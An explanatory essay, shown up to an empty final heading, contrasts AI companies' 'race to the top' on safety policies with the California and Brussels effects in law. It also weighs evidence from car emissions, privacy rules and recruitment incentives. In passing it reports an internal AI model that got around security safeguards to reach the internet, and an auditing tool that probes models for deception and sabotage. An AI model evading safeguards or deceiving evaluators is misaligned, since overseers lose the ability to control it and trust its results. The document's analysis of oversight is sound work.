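# "Race to the top" in AI safety and in political economy: two meanings and how to judge the evidence

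## The two meanings of "race to the top"

A race to the top is competition that raises standards, the opposite of a race to the bottom. Political economists use the term for governments that tighten their laws, while AI companies, Anthropic above all, use it for firms that match one another's safety practices. Some claims about AI policy combine the two uses. A typical argument starts in September 2023, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy on catastrophic risks from its AI. Within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies, and California, New York and the European Union then began to require them. People who make this argument conclude that voluntary safety standards spread and that one careful company can raise standards across a whole industry.

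Anthropic (2026) gives nearly this account in its announcement of the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company counts the other firms' policies among the RSP's successes and writes that the principles behind them helped to inform early AI law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, similarly reports that Anthropic was first, that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, and that these served as a foundation for regulation in the same three places. GovAI's statement about the companies describes only the order of events, while Anthropic makes a causal claim when it writes that its policy "did encourage" the others. Anthropic's main evidence for that claim is how soon they followed.

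### Developers, frameworks and jurisdictions

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples.

A safety framework, such as Anthropic's RSP, is a developer's published policy on how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards follow. The RSP originally consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place. One such level concerned giving people with fairly modest resources help with chemical and biological weapons. The matching safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and automatic filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic switched on these safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025.

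No law required Anthropic to write its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, delivered in November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive described the RSP as a formal directive of the company's board, which ultimately answers to an outside panel with no financial stake in the firm. This arrangement is a form of enforcement, but Anthropic set it up itself.

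A jurisdiction is a state, country or union of countries that makes and enforces its own law, such as California or the European Union. A developer can bind only itself, but a jurisdiction can compel every developer subject to its law, including those that would rather not comply.

### Two definitions

In the corporate sense, a race to the top happens when one firm's safety practices lead rival firms to match them, although no law requires it. In Anthropic's words, companies become "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) uses the term to mean leading by example, helped by market-like pressure on other firms, and rules out the reading in which a careful company hurries to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

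In the regulatory sense, a race to the top happens when jurisdictions raise their legal standards towards those of a stricter one. Firms contribute to this because they want to sell in the stricter jurisdiction's market. The political scientist David Vogel named the resulting upward pull the California effect.

A third term, voluntary norm diffusion, is weaker than either of these. It means the spread of a practice among firms that no law obliges to adopt it. In the corporate sense of "race to the top", a practice spreads because one firm's example influences its rivals, but diffusion can happen without that cause. In Britain, for example, six leading AI companies released their safety policies on the same day because the government had asked them to, according to 15 academics and other experts writing for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge.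 Some of the six may also have been watching each other, but the shared date is not evidence that they were.

| | Corporate sense | Regulatory sense |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A frontier developer, then its rivals | A strict jurisdiction, then other jurisdictions |
| What changes | Company practice | Law |
| What pushes it | Competition for staff, customers and reputation | Firms' wish to keep access to a large, strict market |
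| Who enforces it | The company itself, through its managers and board | Regulators and courts |
| How it can be undone | The company revises or drops its policy | Lawmakers amend or repeal the law, or a court strikes it down |

The last row has already mattered in practice. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the 2026 revision written from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always change the policy. The policy had also long included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments. Lawmakers weaken laws too, but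 they have to vote to do so, while a developer needs only the approval of its own leadership.

### The phrase in political economy

The regulatory sense developed in response to critics of globalisation, who argued that once capital can move freely, governments will weaken labour and environmental rules to keep or attract business. Vogel and Kagan collected essays meant to show that economic integration can, in some circumstances, strengthen consumer and environmental standards instead.

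American lawyers had already argued over such a race in the Delaware debate, which was about US states competing to have companies incorporate under their law. Ahdieh (2009), *Trapped in a Metaphor*, traces the vocabulary. In 1974 William Cary, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, described a "race for the bottom". He argued that states wanted the fees and managers chose the state, so states gave managers more freedom at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter's 1977 reply became the standard citation for a race to the top, although he didn't use those words until 1982. By 1989 he had softened the phrase to a "leisurely walk". "Top" also had a narrower meaning than it has now. It meant corporate law that is best for shareholders, which need not be stricter or protect the public, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware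 Effect* (2017) explains.

Ahdieh's main complaint, which bears closely on the AI case, is that the single metaphor had merged two competitions, one among states for company charters and another among managers for investors' money. Winter's argument rested on the competition among managers, who need capital and so have reason to treat shareholders well. On Ahdieh's reading, later scholars left out the managers and spent some thirty years crediting the good results to competition among states, partly because both competitions were called a race.

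Vogel's version of the phrase concerns public protection, and it is the one that matters for AI law. The introduction to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the volume Vogel and Kagan edited, presents the California effect as a race to the top, towards stringency. It also reports that the volume's ten essays found both movement towards stricter standards and continued divergence between countries. One of the essays, by Daniel Gitterman, has a third possibility in its title, a march to a minimum floor. So even in political economy, the upward race happens only under some conditions, and researchers have to look for it case by case.

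### The phrase in AI

Among AI researchers, too, the fear of a downward race came first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies building similar systems will each spend money on safety only up to the point where it would bring a better return elsewhere. A race makes speed more valuable, so companies reach that point at a lower level of safety spending. If one company then cuts its safety work to move faster, the others come under pressure to do the same. At the extreme, the cuts continue until winning is barely worth it, even counting every advantage of being first.

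*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) restates the worry and quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company says it is concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The paper proposes that developers coordinate and collaborate on safety research. Anthropic's idea instead keeps the competition and tries to change what companies compete on.

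The earliest documented use of "race to the top" by an AI company dates from 25 July 2023, though people may well have said it earlier. Anthropic's long strategy statement from that March, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), warns of "competitive races" but does not contain the phrase. It appears four months later in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee. Anthropic had just launched Claude 2, and Amodei called the model's safety measures a contribution towards a "race to the top" on safety, adding that he hoped others in the industry would raise the bar further. This is the corporate sense of the phrase, in which one firm sets an example and rivals are expected to respond. But Amodei paired the idea with a request for law from the start, asking Congress in the same testimony to consider making safety tests mandatory for all new models.

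Others took up the phrase within months. City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a 'race to the top' in AI safety* reports that Jared Kaplan, another of the company's founders, used it at a Bloomberg technology conference. Experts at the Leverhulme Centre, who had no product to promote, also used it. They scored the six companies' policies against the British government's list of best practices, found that no company met more than 82% of them, and hoped that publishing the comparison would encourage a race to the top. Their version doesn't need a leading firm, because the pressure on companies comes from a public ranking.

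Anthropic has also applied the term to more than written policies. In *Red teaming and model evaluations*, a response to questions from the British government, the company says that it gave away costly material from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to encourage a race to the top, and that people had downloaded one dataset hundreds of thousands of times. The downloads show interest in the dataset, but not whether any rival's model became safer as a result.

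People still use the phrase and argue over it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, equates it with making safety "something on which AI companies compete". A month later, he publicly defended the strategy against Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*.

### Where the two senses meet

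"Race to the top" is a fair name both for a firm leading its rivals and for a strict jurisdiction leading its neighbours. But it is a mistake to count evidence for one as evidence for the other.

The two meanings are easy to confuse. In his remarks at the UK summit, Amodei said he wanted a race to the top in which "both companies and countries build off each others' ideas". This is coherent as a hope, and he added that policies like the RSP were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. As a description of evidence, it combines claims that need to be assessed separately, and so does the claim about Anthropic, its rivals and the laws. OpenAI's framework is relevant to the corporate sense. New York's law would be relevant to the regulatory sense if the state had modelled it on California's because firms wanted access to California's market. Lawmakers adopting what companies already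 do fits neither definition, because no firm is matching a rival and no jurisdiction is catching up with a stricter one. And once a law requires frameworks, a company that publishes one may only be obeying it.

### Five checks

Five questions distinguish these strands. They are best asked in this order, because it is hard to look for the cause of a change before knowing who changed.

1. Whose behaviour changed? The answer should name firms or jurisdictions. In the claim about Anthropic both did, at different times, and each change needs evidence of its own.
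2. What caused the change? That one event came after another is weak support. Rivals may have copied the leader, but they may also have answered a government's request or prepared for a law they saw coming.
3. What would have happened anyway? Amodei himself credits the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, with first suggesting responsible scaling policies. Other developers could have taken the idea from there, perhaps later or in a weaker form, had Anthropic never published.
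4. Did conduct change, and did the change last? A framework is a document. Conduct means the tests a developer runs, the safeguards it switches on and the releases it delays, and a company can reverse any of these without announcing it.
5. Who gets credit when law follows? A company may have supplied the model for a rule and shown that firms can live with it. Lawmakers supplied the obligation, and they extended it to firms that had never volunteered.

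## How strict laws spread between jurisdictions through market access

Vogel named the California effect after the state because of its strict limits on car exhaust. California was too big a market for carmakers to give up, so they paid for the research and new production lines they needed to keep selling there. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, recounts how other US states then tightened their standards to match. Firms usually fight costly rules, but Vogel argues that a firm that already obeys a strict rule in one place has less reason to fight it in another, and may even want it.

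### From one market's rule to another's law

The mechanism has six steps.

1. A jurisdiction with a large market adopts a strict rule about a product.
2. Firms based elsewhere have to meet the rule or stop selling there. If the market is worth more to them than compliance costs, they comply.
3. Having paid to redesign the product, these firms would lose little if their own government adopted the same rule. They might save money, because they could build more of their output to one design.
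4. Rivals that sell only at home have not paid for a redesign. A strict law at home would raise their costs and so help the exporters.
5. The exporters stop opposing such a law, or lobby for it.
6. The home government, facing less resistance from industry, raises its standard.

Exporters often lobby alongside campaign groups. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* describes these alliances as coalitions of Baptists and bootleggers, after two groups in American history that both gained from bans on selling alcohol. The environmentalists are the Baptists, who want the rule for its own sake, while the exporting firms are the bootleggers, who want it because it disadvantages their competitors.

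European car politics followed this pattern. In 1970 the United States adopted standards meant to cut exhaust emissions by 90 per cent. Germany and Britain, the two large European exporters of cars, proposed that Europe adopt the American limits. France, which exported few cars to the United States, vetoed the proposal, and Europe settled on more moderate standards, according to Saikawa. Germany pushed for stricter standards again in the 1980s. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, report that German carmakers already built cars for the American market that could meet stricter limits, and that raising Europe's standards gave them an advantage over some European rivals, at least for a while. The carmakers' interests strengthened the German government's case for a stricter law, but public demand for one had other causes, including worry about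 acid rain.

### De facto and de jure spread

A strict rule can spread de facto, when firms choose to apply it elsewhere without any other law changing, or de jure, when other jurisdictions write it into their own law. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, uses the example of Apple, which put USB-C on iPhones worldwide from the iPhone 15 onwards after the European Union required it as a common charging socket. This spread was de facto, because Apple could have kept its own connector in other countries. The carmakers' lobbying aimed at de jure spread.

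People often use "California effect" for both the spread of strict laws and the spread of products that meet them, but Vogel's claim was about laws. He argued that California's rules gave carmakers a reason to lobby for similar rules elsewhere. As Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects*, Vogel never suggested that those rules changed the cars on sale in states without similar ones.

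The legal scholar Anu Bradford shifted attention to the de facto kind and coined the term "Brussels effect" for the European Union's influence on global business. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, argues that other governments often never adopt the stricter law. Instead, companies run much of their worldwide business by the EU rule, while American competition, privacy and food safety law stays the same. Many companies would prefer a different rule, but giving up European customers would cost them more than complying. Bradford holds that when other governments do follow with their own laws, companies have usually adjusted already, which makes those laws easier to put into effect.

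### One production line or two

Suppose a firm sells 60,000 units a year at home, where the law is lax, and 40,000 in a stricter market abroad. It can build every unit to the strict rule on one production line, or pay $4 million a year to run a second line for the home market. The exported units have to comply either way, so the choice depends on whether making the other 60,000 comply would cost more than $4 million a year.

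If compliance costs $50 a unit, building the home units to the strict rule adds $3 million. That is cheaper than a second production line, so the firm keeps one line, and customers at home get the stricter product although no law there requires it. Above about $67 a unit, a second line is cheaper and the firm splits production. At $100 a unit, for example, building the home units to the strict rule would add $6 million.

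| | Compliance at $50 a unit | Compliance at $100 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of building home units to the strict rule | $3 million | $6 million |
| Cost of a second line | $4 million | $4 million |
| Cheaper choice | One line | Two lines |
| What a strict law at home would add to the firm's costs | Nothing | $2 million |

The firm's choice also depends on where it sells. If 90,000 of its 100,000 units went to the home market, even an extra $50 a unit would add $4.5 million in costs, and the firm would split its production.

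The last row of the table shows why a firm might lobby for a strict law at home. If compliance costs $50 a unit, the law adds nothing to the firm's costs, while a rival that sells only at home has to start paying $50 a unit. At $100 a unit, the firm would pay $6 million to make its home units comply but save the $4 million second line, for a net cost of $2 million. That is about $33 for each home unit, against $100 for the domestic rival. If the law raised home prices by more than $33 and sales held steady, the firm would gain. So a firm can have reason to support a strict law at home even if it has never applied the rule there by choice, and de jure spread can happen without de facto spread.

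The firm could also leave the strict market. Staying costs it $5 million a year in the cheaper case and $8 million in the more expensive one, or $125 and $200 per exported unit. If it earns less than that on each exported unit, it will withdraw, and the strict rule will not affect what it sells at home.

### When the effect is likely

Four conditions make this kind of spread more likely:

- The strict market is large compared with the firm's other markets, so that leaving would hurt.
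- Regulators there can catch and punish firms that break the rule.
- The rule attaches to the product itself, so that officials can turn away goods that fail it.
- Making separate versions for separate markets costs more than making everything to the strict rule.

Bradford adds that the rule should cover something that cannot move away. European consumers stay in Europe whatever the EU does, whereas capital can leave if financial rules become too strict.

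The product condition rules out much environmental law. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* quotes the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's example of steel. Steel from a furnace that emits a lot of sulphur dioxide is indistinguishable from steel made with the most expensive emission controls, so the buyer has no safety reason to refuse it and the producer has no reason to adopt the buyer's stricter rules. Consistent with this, the same volume cites research by Golub showing that the European Union often settled close to the level of its greener members on product rules, such as those for car emissions and energy efficiency, but often settled for the lowest common denominator on production rules, such as those for large industrial plants. Even the product rules did not spread through trade alone, because EU institutions could impose one standard on every member.

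Two trade disputes show that the cost of changing the law matters too. The European Community banned fur from countries that allowed leg-hold traps, which led Canada, and to a lesser extent the United States, to strengthen its policies. The ban was about how trappers caught animals, so by the product condition it should have failed, but changing the rules cost the exporting countries fairly little. Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones closed an important export market to the United States, but the United States did not change its rules because meeting the European standard would have been expensive. The political scientist Sebastiaan Princen, who compared the disputes, could not determine how much each factor contributed.

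### The evidence from cars

Cars are a favourable test for Vogel's theory because emission limits apply to the car itself, governments can keep out cars that fail them, and manufacturers save a lot of money by building the same engines and parts in large numbers.

Perkins and Neumayer graded the emission standards of up to 147 developing countries from 0 (no standard, or one weaker than the EU's first "Euro" standard) to 4 (equivalent to Euro 4). They measured each country's exports of cars and car parts, giving more weight to exports to countries with stricter standards. Countries that scored higher on this export measure between 2003 and 2007 tended to have stricter standards in 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in the measure was associated with 90.2 per cent higher odds of having a standard one step stricter. For a country with a one-in-three chance of having reached a given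 step, that would raise the chance to nearly one in two.

Rich countries tend to export more cars and have stricter rules, so comparing countries can mislead. But the link between exports and stricter standards held when Perkins and Neumayer controlled for income and when they compared each country with itself from 1993 to 2008. General openness to trade made no detectable difference, which supports Vogel's emphasis on selling to strict markets. A similar rise in foreign investment in a country's car industry was associated with 44.7 per cent higher odds of a stricter standard in 2008, but this association disappeared once Perkins and Neumayer controlled for general openness, and the data over time had too many gaps to settle the question.

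These figures do not show that exporters lobbied for the standards. Perkins and Neumayer suggest other reasons for the same pattern. A government might follow the example of the countries it trades with, or tighten its standards to make its carmakers more competitive abroad.

Saikawa studied the first standards strict enough to require catalytic converters, devices that clean a car's exhaust. By 1976, only the United States and Japan had adopted them. By 2009, 67 countries had adopted them, including 36 developing countries, and none had repealed them. Using data on 129 countries from 1980 to 2000, Saikawa found that a country was more likely to adopt the standards in a given year if a larger share of its car exports went to countries that already had them. Saikawa's main estimate implies that, with other factors held equal, a country sending all its car exports to such markets had about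 six times the odds of adopting in any year as a country sending none.

Countries with a weaker position in the world car trade were also more likely to adopt emission standards. Saikawa argues that their firms fitted cleaner technology to stand out from foreign competitors, then asked their governments to require it at home. The link between trade position and adoption is less certain in developing countries.

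Trade influenced adoption, but countries were also more likely to adopt the standards if they belonged to more international environmental organisations and if more countries had already done so. Saikawa treats these as signs of imitation and learning. The list of 67 countries alone therefore does not show how many acted because of their exports.

Saikawa's interviews in China provide more direct evidence of the lobbying. Until the early 1990s, Chinese carmakers sold almost entirely at home, and their few exports went mainly to developing countries without standards. This changed in the mid-1990s as more countries adopted standards. Managers, researchers and officials told Saikawa that firms with the necessary technology had lobbied for the European standards. China adopted them in 2000 over strong opposition from domestic firms. The government also wanted cleaner air and a more advanced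 car industry, but the split among the firms is still what we would expect from Vogel's account.

### The evidence from factories and websites

Cars may be unusual. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) asked whether California led other American states on pollution more generally. They used data on each state's pollution reduction costs from 1977 to 1994 to test whether states judged themselves against one another. They found "at best a minor role for California". Even its immediate neighbours did not appear to follow it.

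This result counts seriously against any general claim that strict states lead others to tighten their rules. It is weaker evidence against Vogel's narrower claim about products, because much of the money spent on reducing pollution goes on factories, and a factory in Nevada can sell its goods in California without meeting California's rules on factory smoke. If anything, the contrast with cars suggests that it matters whether a rule applies to the product itself.

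Privacy law offers a test of de facto spread in a digital industry. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, Google, Facebook and several other leading companies extended their new privacy terms to users everywhere, which many commentators saw as an example of the Brussels effect. Frankenreiter checked whether other companies had done the same, using weekly copies of the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019. Many American services changed their policies, but only a small minority adopted GDPR-compliant policies worldwide. Most of those that rewrote their policies to meet the EU's requirements limited at least some of the new protections to Europeans.

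So the best-known companies were not representative of the rest. Frankenreiter also doubts that the cost of treating Europeans and Americans differently explains why some companies applied the rules everywhere. A company might instead do so to attract customers who value privacy, or to look responsible. Frankenreiter used privacy policies because outsiders often cannot see what companies do with data, but the policies are only an indirect measure.

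The GDPR had more influence on lawmakers. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, credits it with inspiring California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020. Crum considers the change in company practice even more important, but gives Apple and Google as examples, and Frankenreiter's data are a reason not to generalise from such large firms.

### Forecasts for European AI law

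In August 2022, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung forecast in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the law would spread both de facto and de jure. They expected de facto spread mainly for some of the products the draft classed as high-risk, such as medical devices and certain systems for managing workers. The whole high-risk class made up an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market.

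Their reasoning resembles the example of the two production lines. If complying means changing a basic feature early in development, a company that wants a non-compliant version for other countries has to maintain two sets of technology. Where products already differ by region, as credit-scoring systems do, a separate European version costs little extra, so they thought the rules were less likely to spread. They also suggested that companies developing foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other firms build products, might follow some EU rules everywhere so that their customers' products would comply by default. They thought de jure spread was most likely among the EU's close trading partners, and that China was more likely than the United States to borrow from the Act. They also considered a California effect possible within America, with state AI laws influencing federal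 law.

Lancieri and colleagues (2025) argue that a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely. They say the outcome depends on how much companies save by selling one product everywhere and how strongly governments disagree about the rules. USB-C could spread because no other government cared much about keeping Apple's old connector. Because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security, Lancieri and colleagues expect them to insist on their own rules, even if that makes AI worse or more expensive. They predict a patchwork of national rules with occasional cooperation, perhaps among allies.

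Companies can also resist strict laws. Lancieri and colleagues report that Apple and Meta held back their latest AI models from Europe because of its regulatory environment. Holding back a product is a way to leave the strict market, although a company may also do it to put pressure on lawmakers. Developers may also be able to train their models outside the EU to avoid its copyright law.

Crum also doubts that the AI Act will spread as the GDPR did, but for different reasons. The dangers of AI are less well understood than those of privacy breaches, and the Act leaves many of its requirements open. Crum expects governments to watch one another and copy selectively, with the EU learning from others as well as teaching them. In August 2025, Crum cautioned that it was too early to judge the Act's spread from experience.

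These forecasts are partly compatible. Siegmann and Anderljung made their most confident predictions about particular products, while Lancieri and colleagues write mostly about entire systems of regulation. Medical software could follow European rules worldwide while governments still disagree about the most capable general-purpose models.

### What firms contribute

In all of these cases, a government sets the standard, and firms help spread it to other jurisdictions by selling the same product everywhere or by lobbying at home. Even when the spread is de facto, the standard originates in law. Apple chose to sell USB-C iPhones outside Europe, but it had to adopt the new socket because of European law.

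Firms may not meet strict standards voluntarily. Saikawa cites a 2007 Vietnamese news article about local carmakers that had the technology to meet strict emission standards but "won't exert themselves unless the government forces them to".

Saikawa's finding about rival exporters comes closest to the corporate sense of "race to the top", since firms used cleaner technology to compete. But Saikawa measured when countries passed laws, and did not test whether one carmaker matched another. The technology was also worth more to exporters because some of the countries they sold to already required it. Research on voluntary standards that spread through buyers is more relevant to the corporate sense, but concerns a different mechanism.

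Confirming the California effect therefore wouldn't provide direct evidence that AI companies will copy a rival's safety policy when no law requires them to. Carmakers had to meet California's limits to sell their cars there, but a developer can ignore Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and still sell its models wherever the law allows. Any pressure to match the policy has to come from something other than market access.

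## How one company's example is meant to move its rivals

In Amodei's argument, the pressure on a rival comes from people it needs: the researchers it wants to hire, its customers, and the journalists and officials who affect its reputation. He made the argument most fully in November 2026, in his second essay on slowing AI development. He wrote that a company that builds carefully at the frontier, publishes what it learns and argues for sensible rules can leave the world with less risk from AI than if the company had never existed.

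Anthropic's own models add to the risk from AI, and its success gives other companies a reason to hurry. Its example therefore reduces the overall risk only if the improvements it brings about elsewhere outweigh both effects.

### Techniques, recruits, customers and public analysis

A developer that finds a better way to shape a model's behaviour or block misuse can publish the method, and rivals can then use it without paying for the research. Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests are a possible example, since some other companies have installed similar filters for requests related to biological weapons. Those companies may have learned from Anthropic, or they may have chosen the same tool independently because they saw the same danger.

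Amodei gives the most detail about recruitment. He writes that many people join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When candidates accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. This might work because a company that has just lost a researcher it wanted, and knows why, has more reason to respond than it would to a campaigner.

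Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this dynamic but sees a flaw in it. Anthropic wants recruits who fit its culture, so a candidate may praise a practice, X, to get the job. The other company then gets a false impression of how much X matters to recruiting. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway, and they should be if X is worth doing. Still, pressure that depends on a false impression could fade once rivals learn what candidates really want. Amodei also tells the story without naming the practices or the companies, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it.

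Amodei claims only that a similar dynamic "sometimes" operates with customers and the media. A business choosing between two models may prefer the developer with the better safety record, and press coverage of one developer's precautions may lead reporters to ask the others about theirs. He compares all these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand and argues that people underestimate them because they are implicit and decentralised. This also makes them hard to check, since a manager who adopts a practice after losing two recruits may never write down why.

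Public risk analysis influences rivals less directly. Amodei hopes that by sharing detailed analyses of AI's dangers, Anthropic will improve how society oversees the technology. This can affect even a rival that does not admire the analysis, because officials and journalists can ask why it has not published its own.

### The effect of being ahead

Amodei believes the leading company can pull others upward "with more force". He adds in a footnote that a follower can do it too, though less powerfully. The leader's greater influence seems plausible for both recruits and customers. If the company with the best model also has the strictest safeguards, its rivals can't tell themselves that safeguards ruin the product.

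But he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. A better model from Anthropic raises the standard that OpenAI and Google have to beat, whatever safeguards it has. Mowshowitz therefore concludes that Anthropic's example starts two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks they don't justify the acceleration, especially as a company can set an example from second place.

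Recent events have sharpened the dispute. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) covers an outside group's conclusion that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, some arguing that it has pushed the whole industry towards AI that builds its own successors. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Both sides could be right about their facts, but nobody has measured Anthropic's net effect, which depends on how fast the other companies would have moved without it.

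### What Anthropic wanted from its policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy was the main practical trial of these ideas. Anthropic lists four original aims:

- Inside the company, the policy would turn safeguards into requirements for training and launching models, so that staff would build them sooner.
- Announcing it would encourage other developers to introduce similar policies, which might become voluntary industry standards or inform the law. Anthropic called this part the race to the top.
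- When a model reached a dangerous level of capability, Anthropic would apply its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- For the most dangerous levels, where one company probably could not provide adequate safeguards alone, governments would by then see the danger and help.

Anthropic considers the internal aim a success. But the plan to build agreement around dangerous capabilities mostly failed, because the company often could not tell whether a model had reached the level in question and so had little evidence to alarm its competitors. In biology, its models pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful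 models are available before they end.

Anthropic introduced its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own and "at reasonable costs". It warns that stricter safeguards may be impossible without collective action. It cites the research organisation RAND on the highest level of security for model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND calls that level "currently not possible" and expects it to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026 partly for this reason.

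### Competition without a leader

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that companies would have improved much of this anyway. Rinehart thinks the hurry to release models has given them powerful incentives to build better tools for alignment, the work of making a model do what its developers and users intend. Many people fear that the hurry instead leads companies to skimp on this work.

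Rinehart's main example is Petri, an automated auditor that Anthropic developed. Petri holds realistic conversations with a model to try to draw out deception, flattery, sabotage and other misbehaviour, and a separate model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has called this the first alignment measure that developers can "hill-climb on", meaning they can change the training, check the score and keep whatever helps. Misalignment scores fell substantially during 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but Rinehart describes xAI as "a different story altogether".

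When developers train their models with a test in mind, the scores can improve faster than the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Rinehart himself warns that the trend may not continue after a large jump in capability.

His argument is good news about competition, but it weakens the case for crediting Anthropic's example. If customers dislike models that deceive them, Google and OpenAI have reason to fix deception even if Anthropic doesn't do so first. Anthropic may still have helped by building the auditor. The falling scores alone can't show whether customer demand or Anthropic's example led to the improvement, since either could lead several companies to improve at about the same time.

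### When a rival matches

None of these channels forces a rival to do anything. A rival will match a practice when it expects the recruits, customers and goodwill it would otherwise lose to be worth more than the practice costs.

The amounts below are invented, and could be in millions of dollars a year.

| What the rival could do | Cost | Loss avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the practice | 10 | 15 | Gain of 5 |
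| Adopt it using the leader's published method | 4 | 15 | Gain of 11 |
| Publish a policy that only resembles the practice | 2 | 12 | Gain of 10 |
| Hold back a new model for several months | 200 | 15 | Loss of 185 |

A rival benefits from matching a practice that costs 10 to adopt and prevents a loss of 15. Recruits, customers and the press can increase the loss a company suffers without the practice, while publishing the technique lowers the cost of adopting it.

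The process can go wrong when the rival can publish an imitation policy, a document that merely looks like the real practice. If the leader keeps its method secret, the rival gains 5 from the real practice and 10 from the imitation, so it publishes the imitation. If the leader shares its method, the rival gains 11 from the real practice, which makes it slightly more attractive than the imitation. Better scrutiny would also work. If outsiders could see through the imitation, so that it saved the rival only 5, the rival would gain 3 from it, less than the 5 it gains from the real practice at its full cost of 10.

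Holding back a model costs 200 and avoids the same loss of 15. The threatened loss would have to grow more than thirteenfold for the rival to match that restraint. A leading company's stronger pull might double the loss to 30, which is still far too little. So the mechanism should spread practices that are cheap and easy to see, such as published policies, test reports and filters that ordinary users rarely notice. It should do much less to encourage long delays. It should also do little to spread precautions that outsiders can't observe, because a company loses few recruits or customers over something they don't know about.

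Some company leaders may want to avoid a catastrophe for its own sake, and employees may threaten to leave unless their company slows down. Such motives belong in *L* and could make it much larger than 15. The condition allows for unselfish companies and assumes only that they have limits.

The cost of restraint also depends on what everyone else does. Suppose 190 of the 200 that a delay costs a company is business lost to competitors who don't wait. If they all waited, the delay would cost each company only 10, and an ordinary concern for recruits and reputation would be enough to justify it. But no company can bring its cost down to 10 by acting alone.

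Amodei divided his September 2026 plan along similar lines. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Limiting the pace of progress was a separate step, which he said requires coordination across the industry and, for some forms of coordination, government support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The plan therefore relies on example for evaluator access but on agreement for pacing, which would put a company acting alone at a greater commercial disadvantage.

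### A delay that cost something

Anthropic has since given up some speed for safety. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It plans to use the time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones.

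If example alone could spread this kind of restraint, we would expect competitors to postpone training too. OpenAI had already done so in September, but because one of its internal models had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's leaders published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Publishing a proposal for common rules demands much less of a company than delaying training.

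Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading only that month, rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. If investors reward a company for waiting, then waiting hurts the company less than the table assumes and could even benefit it. But one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence that they do. Investors may instead have liked the promise of better security, or thought Congress had become more likely to slow Anthropic's competitors too.

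### A model of the race

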